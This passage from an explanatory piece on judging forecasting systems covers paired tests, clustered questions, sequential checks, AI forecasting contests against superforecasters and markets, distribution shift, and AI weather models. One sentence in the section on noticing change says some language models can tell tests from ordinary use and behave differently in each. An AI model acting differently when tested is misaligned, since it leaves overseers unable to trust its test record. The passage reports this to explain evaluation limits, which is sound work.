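When both systems answer the same questions, a hard question raises both errors, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Alur and colleagues test these paired differences, noting that separate margins of error for each system's score could hide a small but consistent advantage. On the 64 live questions, their system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 0.2, the standard error was 0.025, more than twice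 the difference in scores. The result is compatible with the system being better than the market, equal to it or worse.

These calculations treat every question as a separate piece of evidence, but questions often share a cause. One storm can decide a week of flood forecasts. In the set that Bosse and colleagues built, 121 of the 1,499 questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could settle many of them at once. If questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth only

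n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 1,000 questions in clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8 and the record is worth about 208 questions. Adding questions to the same 50 clusters would hardly help, because at that correlation no cluster can ever be worth more than five independent questions. The town needs more storms.

An analyst can calculate a margin of error for such a record by repeatedly drawing whole clusters of questions at random and measuring how much the average varies. Zhang and Stadie do this, grouping questions by source and month. Clusters are harder to define when one event, such as an election or a pandemic, affects nearly every question. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating a backtest over several separate periods so that no single event determines all the results.

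### Picking a winner and checking as results arrive

Testing many systems and keeping the best one exaggerates its skill. Suppose 20 equally good systems each forecast 300 questions, and luck moves their scores independently with a standard error of 0.0115. On average, the best of the 20 will appear 0.022 better than it is. The winner should therefore be judged on new questions. Dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of systems compared also makes the test stricter.

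Overconfidence can also improve a forecaster's chance of being picked. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss decides whether a long series of further coins lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. An honest forecaster says 50% for every coin and gets a logarithmic score of 0.69 in either case, where lower is better. One that bets on the first case by always saying 67% averages 0.64 if right and 0.87 if wrong. It does worse than the honest forecaster on average, but has an even chance of beating it. If another forecaster makes the opposite bet, the honest one will almost certainly not come first in a long contest. The winner of a real forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to structuring his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

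Checking the results too often creates a similar problem. The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies when the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand and checks the results once. If the analyst checks ten times at regular intervals and stops at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 19%, and with unlimited checks it approaches 100%. Early leads on public leaderboards deserve the same suspicion. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026. By April, three of them had dropped below it as more questions settled.

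The likelihood ratio offers a test that remains valid however often anyone checks it. The ratio of forecaster B to forecaster A always equals the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets all she has every evening on whether the river will flood. She bets at the odds implied by A's forecasts and divides her money between "flood" and "no flood" in the proportions that B forecasts. If A's probabilities are correct, every bet is fair and no stopping rule can raise her expected fortune above one unit. Her chance of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise she could plan to stop there and expect a profit.

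The town can therefore check the ratio every morning and reject A's forecasts as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting them if they are correct. At B's average rate of gain over the wet winter, the ratio would have reached 20 in about four weeks. B must commit to each forecast before the outcome, so the test depends on reliable time-stamps. Rejecting A's probabilities doesn't show that B's are right.

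### Rare and grave failures

For some uses, the average score matters less than the chance of a single disaster, such as a severe flood without a warning. If a system fails at a rate r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is about 1%, this chance is 5% for 300 trials, so 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, the upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. With one failure, supporting the 1% bound would take about 470 trials.

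Only trials in which the failure could have occurred should count. A system can miss a flood only on a day when there is one, so at 3 flood days in every 100, the town would need about 27 years to collect 300 such trials. Collecting 300 independent trials would take even longer, because floods cluster in storms.

Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven by humans, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts this at more than 12 years of non-stop driving for 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving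 alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Some software has to meet far stricter requirements. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the dependability demanded of critical software was often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the paper arose from requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by operation alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours, about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

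A long run without failure gives little assurance that a system will run for equally long again without failing. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failing. For example, a system that has run for a year without failing has a 50% chance of running for a second year without failing.

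Other evidence can improve on this. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, objects that nobody would build a car without first taking many precautions to justify confidence in it. The researcher and his colleagues therefore ask how much failure-free driving adds to that confidence. For a simple version of their question, suppose a flood system is either safe, meaning it misses 1 flood in 100,000, or unsafe. The table applies Bayes' rule to a record of 300 independent floods without a miss.

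| Prior probability that the system is safe | After the record, if "unsafe" means 1 miss in 100 | After the record, if "unsafe" means 1 miss in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 13% |
| 50% | 95% | 57% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 92% |

The record is strong evidence against a system that misses 1 flood in 100, because such a system would have only a 5% chance of detecting all 300 floods. A system that misses 1 in 1,000 would have a 74% chance, so the same record is little evidence against it. In the right-hand column, nearly all of the confidence comes from whatever justified the prior probability, such as tests of the system's parts, an analysis of how it can fail, or an independent alarm on the gauge. The post also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the conclusion depends heavily on the confidence people can justify before operation begins.

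## How AI forecasters have scored against people and markets

The longest live records of AI forecasting come from public contests, chiefly ForecastBench, FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup. During 2026, the best AI systems roughly caught up with the best human forecasters in all of them. The significance of this result depends on how each contest scores forecasts and which people it uses for comparison.

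### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The rest are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), market questions are the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out base rates, which suits a language model.

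Entrants answer different sets of questions, so raw Brier scores would favour whoever got the easy ones. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on the forum of the forecaster Nuño Sempere, sets out the correction as it appears in the benchmark's public code. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market's own price on the day forecasts are due. Write f for the forecast, m for that price and y for the outcome. Then

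adjusted score = average of (f − y)² − (m − y)².

A score below zero means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from how other forecasters did on them.

The leaderboard converts the result into a "Brier Index":

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average squared error over all settled market questions, 0.077 in August 2026. On this scale 100 is perfect and, as Epoch AI notes, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. According to Dominus, the institute tested its adjustment in simulations where the true ranking of the forecasters was known. Rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

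The human comparison group is 39 superforecasters, people selected for their past accuracy, who answered once, on 21 July 2024. The leaderboard uses the median of their forecasts. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had settled. Market and dataset questions each make up half of the overall score, so each settled market question carries about nine times the weight of a settled dataset question.

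### The parity claim

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The top entry came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

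The institute tested each system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true, was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, a first for an AI system. Dominus calculated these intervals for the market questions in August (the index intervals follow from the formula above):

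| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 | 73.3 to 80.9 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 | 72.6 to 79.6 |

Cassi leads the human forecasters by 0.0047 in adjusted score. They answered different questions, so their errors should be nearly independent. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a Cassi lead of about 0.029 to a human lead of about 0.020. A human lead of 0.020 would be larger than the superforecasters' margin over the market. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

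The institute makes a stronger claim about dataset questions, on which it thinks many AI systems are probably ahead of the superforecasters. Its preliminary leaderboard scores only those questions and ranks a system once 225 of them have settled. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on it. The institute considers these early rankings fairly stable but not final.

### The age of the human baseline

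Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the AI systems had been compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, working largely alone and with little chance to update. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts provides part of the benefit of a group, but not the benefit of discussion or later news.

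The adjusted score partly addresses the complaint about age, because it compares each forecaster with the market on that forecaster's own questions instead of comparing a 2024 error directly with a 2026 error. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had been given an unusually favourable mix of questions, and found that correcting for the mix would move their score by only 0.0006.

This reply assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026, which nobody has shown. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) describes the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket as "inundated" by AI use. If AI traders have made prices more accurate, the comparison is unfair to the AI systems, because they face a harder market than the superforecasters did. It is unfair to the superforecasters if many new casual bettors have made prices less accurate.

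The superforecasters' published index for market questions fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed. The newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C and so lowered the index. Two forecasters' index values are therefore comparable only if they're from the same date.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objected that the results of another single round would also go out of date, and proposed a continuing contest with regular updates and questions from real decision makers. Good Judgment also doubts that all the market questions need much judgement. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach much like a dataset question.

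### What copying a market price earns

For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted these prices as forecasts would get an index of 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the August leaderboard, 204 did no better.

Copying the market price works because the price is already a good forecast. About half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so copying it gives a nearly right answer on most of those. The institute's own test models answered the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by just copying the price.

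The adjusted score removes this advantage. Its formula for a single question can be rewritten as

(f − m)(f + m − 2y),

which is zero whenever the forecast equals the price. Only departures from the price count. Suppose that the price is 60% and a forecaster says 80%. If the event happens, the forecaster gains 0.12 on the market, and if it doesn't, the forecaster loses 0.28. The departure pays on average only if the true chance is above 70%, halfway between the two figures.

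Dominus applied this measure to the 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction that limits the expected share of false findings across the 527 tests to 5%. This is consistent with the parity claim, because two forecasters can be equally good without either having a proven lead over the market.

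Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that these two p-values can be used without correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its comparison group in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it already led the leaderboard, a ranking based on many of the same results.

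The test was also a little harder than Dominus's description suggests. *The Copier Line* describes a comparison with the price forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score uses the price on the due date, ten days later. The later price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843), so someone who copied the price they were shown would appear to lose to the market by about 0.008. The institute uses the later price because entrants with web access could look it up. Measured against the older price, every entry would do somewhat better, and a few leads might survive the correction.

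A forecaster can score worse than the market price and still have information that the price lacks. Suppose the market price is 60% on every question, while the true chance is 70% on half of them and 50% on the rest. An overconfident forecaster gives 90% on the first half and 30% on the second. Its forecasts are off by 20 points and the market's by 10, so its adjusted score is 0.03, a clear loss. But moving the price one third of the way towards the forecaster gives the true chances, 70% and 50%. An analyst can test for such information by choosing the best weighting of forecaster and price on one part of the record, then checking whether that mixture beats the price alone on the rest.

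A close match with the market price doesn't prove that an AI system copied it. In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price, but good independent forecasters often agree, and entrants don't publish what information their systems were given. The superforecasters used the price too, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right".

A *Financial Times* test, summarised by Good Judgment, provides direct evidence of reliance on prices. The newspaper backtested an AI system against the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system did about as well as the market, and in its reasoning for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In September 2025 the superforecasters put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s,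 and the Federal Reserve did cut rates. But it makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered about fourteen, too few to establish who had the better judgement.

Betting is another way to measure what a forecaster adds, since a trader can't profit in the long run by agreeing with the market price. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% on $100,000 since June by betting on Kalshi where its AI disagreed with the market. A gain over about three months could easily be luck. A developer at Preseen, another forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, out of a very large field, so it is a poor guide to what such systems usually earn.

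### FutureEval

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) avoids the problem of an old baseline by collecting new human forecasts. It has a leaderboard of models that all run on one fixed prompt, and tournaments in which developers enter their own complete forecasting systems, called "bots". Some of the tournament questions are also answered by "Pros", professional forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site.

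Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of those questions. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, explains how Metaculus kept the comparison fair. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't help a bot get onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

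On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability that the Pros gave it. This is the difference between their logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
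|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots' score of −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 means that they typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026 the shortfall was about 1%. The Pros' lead in that 2025 quarter was nearly twice the 10.5 points by which forecaster B beat forecaster A, who always forecast the base rate, in the wet winter. There was no comparison with Pros between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, so the table can't show whether the bots improved gradually or suddenly.

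The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 93.5% probability that they are equally accurate. The summer gap is closer to zero than the spring gap, but its approximate interval in the table, calculated from the p-value, is wider. The result is compatible with a lead of 6 points for either side.

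A test may fail to find a difference because it has too few questions. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the Pros' 8.9-point lead was also not statistically significant, but they won clearly in the next two seasons.

Showing that the two teams are equal requires a different test. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the whole interval lies within that margin. The spring result would pass with a margin of 5 points either way but fail with a margin of 2, and the summer result would fail with both. Nobody set a margin beforehand, so the results show at most that any remaining gap between the two teams is probably small.

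### The Metaculus Cups

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and hundreds of people and AI systems entered in summer 2026. On 5 September an AI system won it for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. In the spring cup, a bot that Metaculus ran on a general-purpose model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with a simple set-up finished 33rd out of 1,130. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants that had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. The autumn cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026), so it had no final result when Metaculus published its summer FutureEval figures.

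A forecaster can place well in such a tournament and still be poorly calibrated. Forecaster C would beat forecaster A on the Brier score, although A was perfectly calibrated and C was badly overconfident. A user who learned only that C came first would not know that its probabilities needed correcting.

Rank also depends on how many questions an entrant answers. In the spring FutureEval tournament, which ranked bots by their total points, FutureSearch came 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five. A bot that answers more questions can likewise overtake a better forecaster who skipped some. Luck and bold forecasts also affect who comes first, since one season produces one winner from a large field.

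### Which systems, questions and time spans the records cover

The systems that matched the best people combine language models with other software. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot built on OpenAI's o3 model still came second out of 96 in Metaculus's tournament. Wilson reports that by spring 2026 the best simple bot, built on GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. Even these simple bots searched the news and combined five forecasts for each question, but the leading entries added more research, more models and their own rules for combining them. Metaculus estimates that good software around a model improves forecasting about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves, while Astral Codex Ten puts ordinary models about six months behind the specialised systems. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that models on its own leaderboard could pass the Pros by the middle of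 2027.

FutureEval's closest results to the Pros also came from a team of selected bots, so a user of one bot shouldn't expect the same accuracy. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, according to Wilson. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

The contest questions concern public events with clear rules for settling them and usually plenty of news coverage. In the spring results, the bot team was ahead by 3.47 points on questions about quantities, but behind by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so that last figure could easily be chance. None of the contests included forecasts about a company's own projects based on its private documents, and good scores on ordinary questions may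 not carry over to conditional ones.

Most of the questions settle within a few months. The spring FutureEval questions opened from January and settled by May. The name of Cassi's leading ForecastBench entry includes the date 10 May 2026, so the market questions behind its August score had apparently run for three months at most. The superforecasters' questions had been open for up to two years, and 33 of the 90 market questions in their set still hadn't been counted in their score. A user who wants the same AI system's forecast for 2030 has no settled predictions of that length to judge it by.

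## When the system or the world changes

A prediction record describes one system under the conditions of its time. If the supplier of the flood-warning system replaces version 2.3 with version 2.4 in January, the forecasts made before then are version 2.3's. They are a reasonable first guide to the new version if the supplier changed little, but only version 2.4's own forecasts can confirm that the two perform alike.

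A change of tools can matter as much as a change of model. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten language models on forecasting 150 Kalshi markets, with and without web search. Search improved every model's overall score. But on political questions, GPT-5.2's Brier score was 0.5% worse than the market's without search and 48% worse with it. Only 30 of the markets were political, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a user who turned on search because of the overall result could have made GPT-5.2's political forecasts worse.

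### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Flood-warning example | Consequence for the record |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The supplier installs version 2.4. | The record describes a system that the town no longer uses. |
| The inputs | A winter brings more melting snow and less heavy rain. | The record's averages reflect the wrong mix of days. |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | A new dam holds back storm water. | The same rain now causes fewer floods. |
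| The measuring instrument | Engineers fit a bridge gauge that reads 10 cm higher. | A peak of 3.95 m now counts as a flood. |

A change in inputs can make a forecaster poorly calibrated even if the river behaves as before. Forecaster B gave 60% to ten rain days, nine of which brought floods, and to ten snow days, three of which did. If the next winter has five such rain days and 15 such snow days, floods should occur on about 45% of them, down from 60%. The town can calculate this from the old record by giving each snow day a weight of 1.5 and each rain day a weight of 0.5. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) cites a general method of this kind. The method works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same and the analyst knows how the mix of inputs has changed.

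The new dam changes that relation, so reweighting old days won't help. The town needs either new outcomes or a calculation of how much water the dam holds back. Label shift is an easier case. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes it as a change in how common each outcome is, while the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. If the share of patients with flu rises from 5% to 20%, the odds of flu for any given set of symptoms rise by a factor of 4.75. If a diagnostic system still gives a patient a 30% chance of flu, that figure should now be 67%.

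A new measuring instrument can show a change that did not happen. The research group METR measures an AI system by its "time horizon", the human working time needed for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of this test on the seven systems measured with both. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. Anyone who joined the two series could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. Seven systems are too few to convert one scale to the other precisely. The flood town could avoid this problem by running its old and new gauges together for a season.

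### Noticing a change

The simplest check is rolling calibration, which compares recent forecasts with recent outcomes. Every evening the town adds up the probabilities from the last 100 days and counts the floods in the same period. For forecaster B's wet winter the probabilities add up to 20, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 3.5. A count of 11 would be a reason to look for a cause, though storms make larger swings more common and daily checking makes false alarms more likely. The check is also slow to detect a change, because fifty days after the dam opens, half of the days in the window are still from before it opened. A 25-day window would react sooner, but it would contain only about five floods, too few to reveal anything but a large change.

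A cumulative-sum alarm, often called CUSUM, doesn't need a fixed window. The town first specifies a change worth detecting, for example that floods now occur half as often as the system states. Each day it calculates how much better this hypothesis explains the outcome than the system's forecast p does, using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

- if the river floods, add ln(½) = −0.69;
- if it doesn't, add ln((1 − p/2)/(1 − p)).

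Whenever the sum falls below zero, the town resets it to zero, so that a long run of good forecasts can't hide a later change. Here the alarm sounds at 3:

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Added | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Flood | −0.69 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 70% | No flood | +0.77 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 60% | No flood | +0.56 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 80% | Flood | −0.69 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 20% | No flood | +0.12 | 0.76 |
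| 6 | 90% | No flood | +1.70 | 2.46 |
| 7 | 60% | No flood | +0.56 | 3.02 (alarm) |

If the system's probabilities are correct, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e³ days, or about 20. Raising the threshold to 5.9 raises this minimum to about a year, but it also delays the detection of real changes. With forecasts like B's and a dam that halved the chance of flooding, the sum would take roughly 120 wet-winter days to reach 5.9, so the flood officer would find out much sooner if an engineer told them about the dam.

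When the system changes, the best check is to run the old and new versions side by side on the same questions. Two versions of one system usually make similar forecasts, so this comparison needs relatively few questions. If the paired differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 200 questions give the usual 80% power to detect a difference of 0.01 in the Brier score. The comparison also helps to find the cause of a problem. If both versions get worse in the same month, the river or the gauge has probably changed, whereas a fault that appears only in version 2.4 suggests that the update is the cause. The town should therefore make sure it can keep using the old version before it accepts the new one.

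Some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use and may behave differently in each. A model's test record may then be a poor guide to its reliability in ordinary use, even for the same type of question.

### Prediction sets that adapt

Some systems give a range instead of a probability, such as "tomorrow's peak will be between 3.1 and 3.9 metres". A range or list of possible outcomes is called a prediction set, and its coverage is how often it contains the actual outcome. Conformal inference builds such sets around any system's predictions. To get 90% coverage, the town takes the system's past errors, finds the size that 90% of them did not exceed, and adds that margin on either side of each new prediction. This works if the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, which is no longer true once a new dam is built.

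Gibbs and Candès adjust the margin after every outcome. Write α for the target miss rate, here 10%, and α_t for the rate that the procedure uses on day t. The margin for that day is the size that a share 1 − α_t of past errors did not exceed. After the outcome, the procedure sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.005, the value used in their experiments, a miss on the first day lowers α_t from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next set. Each success raises α_t by 0.05 percentage points, so nine successes undo one miss.

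They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. They plotted four stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. On these stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods differed from 90% by no more than would be expected by chance. The fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

They also prove that after T days, whatever generates the outcomes, the actual miss rate differs from α by at most

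(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

With α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.005, this bound is about 50 percentage points after one year and 5 after ten. Raising the step size γ to 0.05 would reduce the one-year bound to about 5 points. But three misses in a row at the start would then push α_t below zero, and the procedure would output an infinitely wide set, which is useless to a flood officer.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the whole series. A procedure could satisfy it with infinitely wide sets on nine days out of ten and empty sets on the tenth. Since floods occur on only 3% of days, a procedure could also meet its 90% target while missing the peak of every flood. Like Foster and Vohra's calibrated forecaster, such a procedure can meet its target on any sequence without knowledge of the river,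 provided it receives each outcome.

### How skill varies over a market's life

A system's measured skill can also depend on when people ask for the forecast. Lee and colleagues collected forecasts at five points between the opening and closing of each market. They withheld the market price from the models and used it as the reference for the skill scores. The table gives the results with web search for the two models that did best at the start among those from the best-known laboratories.

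| Point in the market's life | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after opening | +17% | +9% |
| One quarter | +6% | −10% |
| Halfway | −14% | −34% |
| Three quarters | −17% | −60% |
| Just before closing | −83% | −96% |

Four of the ten models beat the market at the start and none did at the end. The models could have fallen behind without forecasting any worse, because the market price improves as traders learn more. If a model's Brier score fell from 0.18 to 0.09 while the market's fell from 0.20 to 0.05, the model's error would halve, but its skill relative to the market would drop from +10% to −80%.

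The models also did better where the market was unsure. Seven of the ten beat prices between 40% and 60%, but all ten did worse than prices below 10% or above 90%. When Claude differed from the market by more than 20 points, its forecast was closer to the outcome in 81% of 68 cases where the market was unsure and 20% of 81 cases where it was nearly certain. A user could therefore give more weight to the model early and to the price later.

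The published comparisons have no margins of error, and the five forecasts for each market aren't independent because they share one outcome. The models may also look better than they were, because the searches relied on date filters, which El Lahib and colleagues found can let through later information.

### AI weather models and unprecedented storms

Traditional weather models calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the laws of physics. AI weather models instead learn from decades of reconstructed past weather, and forecasting centres already use some of them in daily operations. Their average record is excellent. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model GraphCast beat the leading physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on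 90% of 1,380 measures. But people most need warning of the worst storms, which contribute very little to such averages.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how the AI model FourCastNet handles storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of the model on weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed every sample with tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals from one version's data, which took out the cyclones of roughly Categories 3 to 5. A control version lost the same amount of data, a quarter of the total, but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

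The control version and one trained on all the data forecast the cyclones' growth fairly well, though both somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones failed. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, and Category 5 in this data began below 970 hectopascals, but this version's forecasts barely went below 980. When the researchers started it from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the cyclone would weaken.

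The output showed no sign of the failure. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of this version's forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, which would have reassured a user who took agreement as a sign of confidence. Its scores on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones were similar to those of the other versions, so someone who compared the three records on ordinary weather would have had no reason to avoid it.

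Some knowledge transferred between regions. The researchers trained further versions that each lacked strong cyclones from just one region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These did much better in the missing region than the version trained without any strong cyclones. For three of 13 Western Pacific cyclones, the version without that region's strong storms did about as well as the one trained on everything. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, even though every version's training data included them. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different processes that drive the two kinds of storm.

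The experiment used one model and one type of weather, but other work supports parts of its findings. *Tianmu-TC* (2026) reports that a cyclone model trained only on the Western Pacific worked in five other ocean regions. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but not the rare paths with a sudden turn.

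Newer AI models express uncertainty by producing many possible forecasts instead of one. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested one such model, FGN, on cyclones from 2025. FGN predicted a storm's location better than ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms, but the peak winds it predicted were too weak and the spread of its forecasts was not well calibrated. Strong cyclones were not withheld from its training, so this result doesn't contradict the FourCastNet experiment.

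The newer models did even better on record heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, examined temperatures in 2022 that exceeded the local 1979–2017 maximum for that month and time of day. Between 39% and 45% of these records were hotter than every one of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, so much of the gap came from calibration. The AI models still had better Brier scores after the correction. However, these were local records, and a temperature that is new to London in July may be familiar in Madrid, so forecasting them is a milder test of novelty than forecasting a cyclone stronger than any in the training data.

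Other studies have found physics-based models better at forecasting records, partly because those studies scored the forecasts differently. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on the same records. The physics-based model tended to score better when only the times when a record occurred were counted. The AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms. Scoring only the extreme days is a mistake because it would favour a system that forecasts a flood every evening. The AI models predicted records too rarely, the physics-based model had more false alarms, and most of the difference in scores came from miscalibration.

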